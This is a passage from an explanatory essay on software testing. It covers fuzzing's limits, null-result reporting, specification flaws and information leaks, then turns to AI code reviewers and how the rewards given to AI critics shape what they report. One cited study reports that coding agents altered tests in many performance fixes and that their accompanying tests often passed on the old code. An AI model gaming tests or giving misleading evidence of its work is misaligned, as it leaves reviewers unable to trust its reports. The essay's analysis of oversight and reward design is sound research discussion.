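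Coverage guidance complicates both methods because a newly found input can make more code reachable. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains why one can't estimate the remaining risk directly in this case and uses the chance of new coverage as a bound on it. The `qsort` example shows that this bound can fail for faults in code the test has already covered.

Running the same search for longer finds new faults more and more slowly. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing nearly 300 programs with AFL and libFuzzer. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same faults in half the time, but the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional faults to be found in the same time. If each additional fault requires twice as many machines, ten additional faults require 1,024 times as many. Böhme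 and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the real number needed would be higher.

The easiest faults tend to appear first. If one fault shows on one input in 1,000, a second on one in 10,000 and a third on one in 100,000, each later fault takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. Growth in code coverage slows similarly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically.

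These results apply to an unchanged fuzzing setup. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours of adding each of these two related image-processing programs, and more than 425 in total. People had already fuzzed ImageMagick so widely that one researcher thought the easily found faults were gone. These findings are another reason to change the harness, generator or build before running the fuzzer for longer.

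### Reporting a null result

A null result is useful to a judge only if the critic describes its search. Even researchers don't always describe or design their searches well. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found problems in the experiments of all of them.

A critic should state which version it tested, which property it checked, how many inputs it ran and discarded, what code they executed, and which inputs it excluded. For a large codebase, it should also list the functions that never ran, the libraries missing from the build, and the limits on input size and running time. With the seed files and random seed, the judge can repeat the search. The critic should also say when it last reached new code, which shows whether coverage was still growing when the search ended.

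A report on the faulty `qsort` might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Target | `qsort` in `sorting.py`, current version |
| Property | The output is ordered and is a permutation of the input |
| Inputs | 10,000 random lists of integers, none discarded |
| Coverage | Every line and branch of `qsort` |
| Excluded | Lists with repeated elements and lists of more than 50 elements |
| Result | No failures, so the 95% upper bound is 0.03% for lists of this kind |

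Coverage is complete and the bound is low, but the function is still faulty. The judge can compare the two exclusions with the docstring, which justifies neither. The judge can also run one input from each excluded group, such as `[0, 0]` and `list(range(2000))`, both of which fail.

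## Flaws that no stated property expresses

Suppose a programmer repairs `qsort` so that it keeps repeated elements and handles long ascending lists. The function is still flawed because Python's built-in `sorted` already does the same job, so the project is maintaining code it doesn't need. No list that a generator draws can reveal this flaw, because the flaw doesn't cause a wrong result on any list.

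### Conditions for a testable fault

To measure how well models write property-based tests, Jing and colleagues first had to decide which faults such tests could detect. A fault had to violate a documented invariant, be triggerable by some Hypothesis generator without a simulated environment, and appear every time on the inputs that trigger it. Many faults in real pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review before merging) don't qualify. Common examples are display errors in user interfaces, faults that depend on the state of a database or the order of network messages, and type errors that break no documented invariant.

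A critic can sometimes do without a simulated environment, for example by having the harness start a real database server, and can sometimes make behaviour repeatable by using schedule control to fix the order of events. But without an invariant, the test has nothing to compare the result with, however many inputs it draws.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, give a rough idea of how many of reviewers' concerns can become tests. They started with human-written comments on 671 pull requests and filtered them in several steps.

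| Step | Comments left |
|---|---|
| All comments by human reviewers | 1,313 |
| GPT-5.2 considered the concern verifiable | 595 |
| GPT-5.2 wrote a test that failed before the author's fix and passed after it | 481 |
| A coding agent that read the comment could make the test pass | 234 |
| The test runs the code | 42 |

The other 192 tests inspect the source text or the interface without running the program, so only 3% of the comments led to a test of the program's behaviour. This figure understates what is possible, because many of the discarded comments were questions or praise, and others were dropped because the coding agent failed. GPT-5.2 may also have searched the source text when it could have tested the behaviour.

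### Wrong and incomplete specifications

A program that follows a wrong specification still passes tests based on it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where developers write rules for coding agents. One rule required the agent to build the project with a Go release that did not yet exist. A critic could have looked up whether the release existed, but no program can decide whether a rule is necessary.

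A critic can sometimes prove that a specification contains a mistake without knowing what the right version would be. Suppose one page of a manual requires `qsort` to keep all items and another requires it to return each number only once. No output for `[0, 0]` can satisfy both. In general, two properties $P_1$ and $P_2$ conflict if

$$\exists x \in X: \; pre(x) \wedge \forall y: \; \neg\big(P_1(x,y) \wedge P_2(x,y)\big)$$

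where $y$ is any possible output. The critic has to find only one such $x$, and for `[0, 0]` the judge can confirm the conflict by reading two sentences. That doesn't tell the judge which sentence to correct, and if both pages contain the same mistake, there is no conflict to find.

An incomplete specification allows results that users don't want. Suppose someone adapts the repaired `qsort` to sort customer records by surname and uses the last record as the pivot instead of the first. Two customers with the same surname can then change places. The output is still ordered and a permutation of the input, so the test passes, but a user who had already sorted the customers by first name can lose that order among customers who share a surname.

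Once somebody writes down that equal records must keep their order, a test can check it by numbering the records before sorting. But this stricter property also rules out fast sorting methods that would suit users who don't care about that order.

### Missing features

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Builds or tests failed in 99 of them. Others lacked logic the reviewers considered necessary, or added features the maintainers did not want.

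To test for either problem, a critic needs a list of what the project should contain. If `qsort` has no option for descending order, the call `qsort(xs, reverse=True)` raises a `TypeError`, but this is a fault only if somebody asked for the option. A critic with a list of requirements can write at least one test for each. The tests won't reveal a requirement that everybody forgot to list, or a listed one that nobody needs.

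### Misreadings shared by the program and the critic

The test of cronie exposed a fault because the program disagreed with the agent's 92-line model of the manual page. If the agent had misread the manual the same way cronie's developers did, the test would have passed.

For example, the schedule `0 0 13 * 5` looks like midnight on every Friday the 13th, but under the manual's rule the job runs on the 13th of each month and also on every Friday. If both the developer and the critic overlooked that rule, the program and the model would agree on every date.

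If the writer of a program and the writer of its test each misread one rule in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they both misread about one rule in 100. If the same AI model wrote both and repeats its mistakes, it could misread as many as one rule in ten both times.

A second implementation written by someone else can expose a shared misreading. The critic can ask the person who wanted the program about a specific case, such as whether this job should run on Friday 6 November 2026. That person doesn't need to understand the 92 lines, but will answer only a few questions, so most schedules remain unchecked.

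### Behaviour that the output doesn't show

Sometimes a rule is clear, but the program's output doesn't show whether the program followed it. Naziri and colleagues call this low observability and give another example from cronie. Each line of a crontab, the file of schedules, is either a job or an environment setting. The manual defines which is which, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a particular line.

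The agent found an indirect way to tell whether cronie reads the line as an environment setting or a job. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 environment settings, so the test writes 1,000 of them and then adds the line. If cronie reads the line as a setting, the file exceeds the limit and cronie reports an error. Otherwise, it accepts the file.

This works, but the test now depends on a limit unrelated to the rule. If the developers raised the limit to 2,000, cronie would accept the file either way. The test would then raise a false alarm about every correctly read setting and miss any job that cronie had mistaken for a setting.

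Naziri and colleagues suggest, but did not try, probes that expose the program's internal decisions. A probe could report directly how cronie read each line, but someone would have to modify the program, and the judge would have to trust that cronie acted on the reported decision.

### Access rules and information leaks

A program can return a normal response to someone who should not receive it. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in libcurl, the library version of curl, that the security firm Aisle found with its AI platform. An application could change its client certificate, which tells a server who is connecting, and libcurl could still reuse a connection opened with the old certificate. The server might then treat one user's request as coming from another. Nothing crashes, and a test that checks only the response's format passes.

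A critic can turn this into a stateful test whose rules change the certificate, send requests, and check that the server always receives the current certificate. But the test covers only the settings its author thought of, and a connection's identity may also depend on a password or a proxy. Other access rules concern what one part of a program may accept from another. For example, a restricted Firefox process could make the trusted main process decode any image as wallpaper. Mozilla says finding this flaw took reasoning that is difficult to automate.

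Some leaks show only when one compares two runs. A login page might answer "unknown user" to one name and "wrong password" to another. Both messages are accurate, but together they let an outsider find out who has an account. To express this as a property, let $u$ be what the outsider enters, $s_1$ and $s_2$ two versions of the secret data, and $O$ everything the outsider can observe:

$$\forall u, s_1, s_2: \; O(u, s_1) = O(u, s_2)$$

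A counterexample is now a pair of runs. The generator draws one entry and two lists of accounts, and the test fails if the page responds differently with the two lists. Naziri and colleagues also compare two runs, to test whether other users' requests affect a language model's response. Failing that test would not necessarily mean that anything private had leaked.

The equation is too strict for most programs. A login page has to reveal whether the password was correct, so someone must decide which differences to allow. Response times can also leak secrets, but they vary even between identical runs, so the test must compare many measurements, and its result is a probability instead of a single input that always fails.

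### Slowness

On an ascending list of 100,000 numbers, the quicksort method in `qsort` makes about 10 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 1.7 million. Both sort the list correctly, so both pass the sorting property.

A time limit turns slowness into a failure, but the same test may pass on a fast computer and fail on a busy one. Counting comparisons avoids this, although it leaves out the time spent on memory and disk access. Someone also has to choose the limit and a large enough input.

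*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied coding agents' attempts to make programs faster, suggests that agents often skip this work. They changed tests in more than a third of their fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload.

Merging didn't guarantee an improvement either. Of 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of a speed-up. A critic can avoid this by running its test on the old and new code on the same machine.

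### Structure, consistency and usability

Most code review comments are about things that don't change what a program computes. Yang, He and Zhou cite earlier studies in which about 75% of comments were about maintainability issues such as readability, naming and structure. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that reviewers rejected as unnecessarily complex because the project's existing themes could do the same thing more simply.

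A critic can support a complaint about duplication with a test that passes. If the repaired `qsort` satisfies `assert qsort(xs) == sorted(xs)` on thousands of lists, the project can probably replace `qsort` with `sorted`. The judge still has to decide whether to keep `qsort` anyway, for instance because the project teaches sorting.

Rules about dependencies are easier to check automatically. Suppose a project's storage code must not import its web interface:

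```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def test_storage_does_not_import_web():
    for path in Path("storage").rglob("*.py"):
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
                assert all(a.name.split(".")[0] != "web" for a in node.names), path
            if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
                assert (node.module or "").split(".")[0] != "web", path
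```

Here the counterexample is a source file. A project has a finite number of files, so the test can check all of them, whereas random tests of `qsort` can never check every list. But a programmer can pass the test by importing `web` through a third module, which keeps the dependency and makes it harder to see.

Tests that check source text can also enforce one particular repair. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a program stored a list of column names in a field limited to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because somebody might enter three names of 60 characters each. Claude Code also objected to the limit but suggested raising it to 400. The test checks the source for `TextField`, so it rejected Claude Code's repair.

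Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the test captures exactly what the reviewer wanted. But the reviewer's example was wrong. Three 60-character names total only 180 characters, and Django, the framework involved, applies the limit to each name separately. A test that ran the program on that example would have passed before the change and exposed the reviewer's mistake.

Consistency often depends on unwritten conventions. In the Lightning-AI project, a reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match the existing code. Once the maintainers document such a convention, a text search can enforce it but can't detect when an exception would be sensible.

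Usability problems can occur on inputs that a property's precondition excludes. The call `qsort([1, "a"])` fails with the message `'<' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'`. The sorting property doesn't cover this input, so tests of that property never examine the message. Yet a user with a list of 10,000 items would want to know which one is wrong. A test could require the message to include the item's position, but only a user can say whether the message is clear.

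### What reading has found

People and models that read code can notice these flaws without a stated property, and they also find ordinary faults that years of fuzzing have missed. The best recent evidence comes from curl. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) calls AI code readers a step beyond compiler warnings, older code analyzers and fuzzing, and reports that remarkably few of their reports were complete false positives. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that, by May 2026, such tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

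The trade publication etn.se attributes the tools' success to their ability to read comments and recognise network protocols, which lets them detect when code doesn't do what its programmers intended. According to the same article, Rogers, who sent curl some of these reports, checked the tools' results by hand and with other models, so the quality of the reports wasn't due to the tools alone.

Stenberg's count doesn't separate faults that fuzzing could never have found from those that a better harness would have found. Mozilla didn't say how many logic errors fuzzers had missed in Firefox. Once an AI critic notices such a fault, it can often write the missing property and a failing test, as with libcurl's certificates.

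Anthropic has since started OSS-Scanner, a service inspired by OSS-Fuzz that repeatedly scans open-source projects for security problems. The curl project has joined, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

### Whether rewards for failing inputs cause neglect

A critic rewarded only for finding failing inputs gains nothing by reporting duplicated code or a confusing message, so it would probably ignore them. A judge that relied on its reports would therefore miss many flaws.

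METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the original problem, so better tests could have caught some of the flaws. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of doing better.

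METR's *Research Update* (2025) reviewed agents' work by hand for five kinds of failure. Only one was missing or incorrect functionality. The others were inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting or typing problems, and code that was hard to read or maintain.

Evidence that rewards cause critics to neglect such flaws is weaker. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves agents along with the reviewers that evaluate them. Its first code reviewer gave a general verdict on quality. The system replaced the reviewer three times, and each replacement concentrated on defects visible in the proposed change. One version failed a change only for "a concrete blocker", and another considered style, test coverage and maintainability last. This fits the prediction, but the system selected reviewers by their scores and did not reward them for failing inputs.

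AI reviewers neglect the same matters even when they are free to comment on anything. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent with human reviewers. The tools commented much less often on design, documentation and maintainability, and more often on tests and unusual inputs. When a coding agent revised the programs using the tools' comments, the revised programs passed only 8% to 27% of the tests based on human comments about maintainability.

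Two annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled comments from the tools useful. Zhang and colleagues think the tools lacked knowledge of each project's conventions. The tools' developers may also have trained the underlying models with rewards for passing tests, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of those rewards.

The gap was even larger for instruction files. Yang, He and Zhou gave three review agents the full repositories, but the agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that people had raised. The agents had no web access, which would have made some factual errors hard to spot, such as the Go release that did not exist.

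Rewarding a critic only for failing inputs would probably make this neglect worse, but removing that reward would not be enough to end it. Jing and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for every specification violation it exposes. This would discourage a critic from stopping after one fault, but the critic would still get no reward for finding a design flaw that violates no specification.

An overseer could separately reward claims that no test can settle, limited to a few per review because the judge has to read each one. The critic should still point to something specific the judge can check, such as two functions that do the same job or two sentences that contradict each other.
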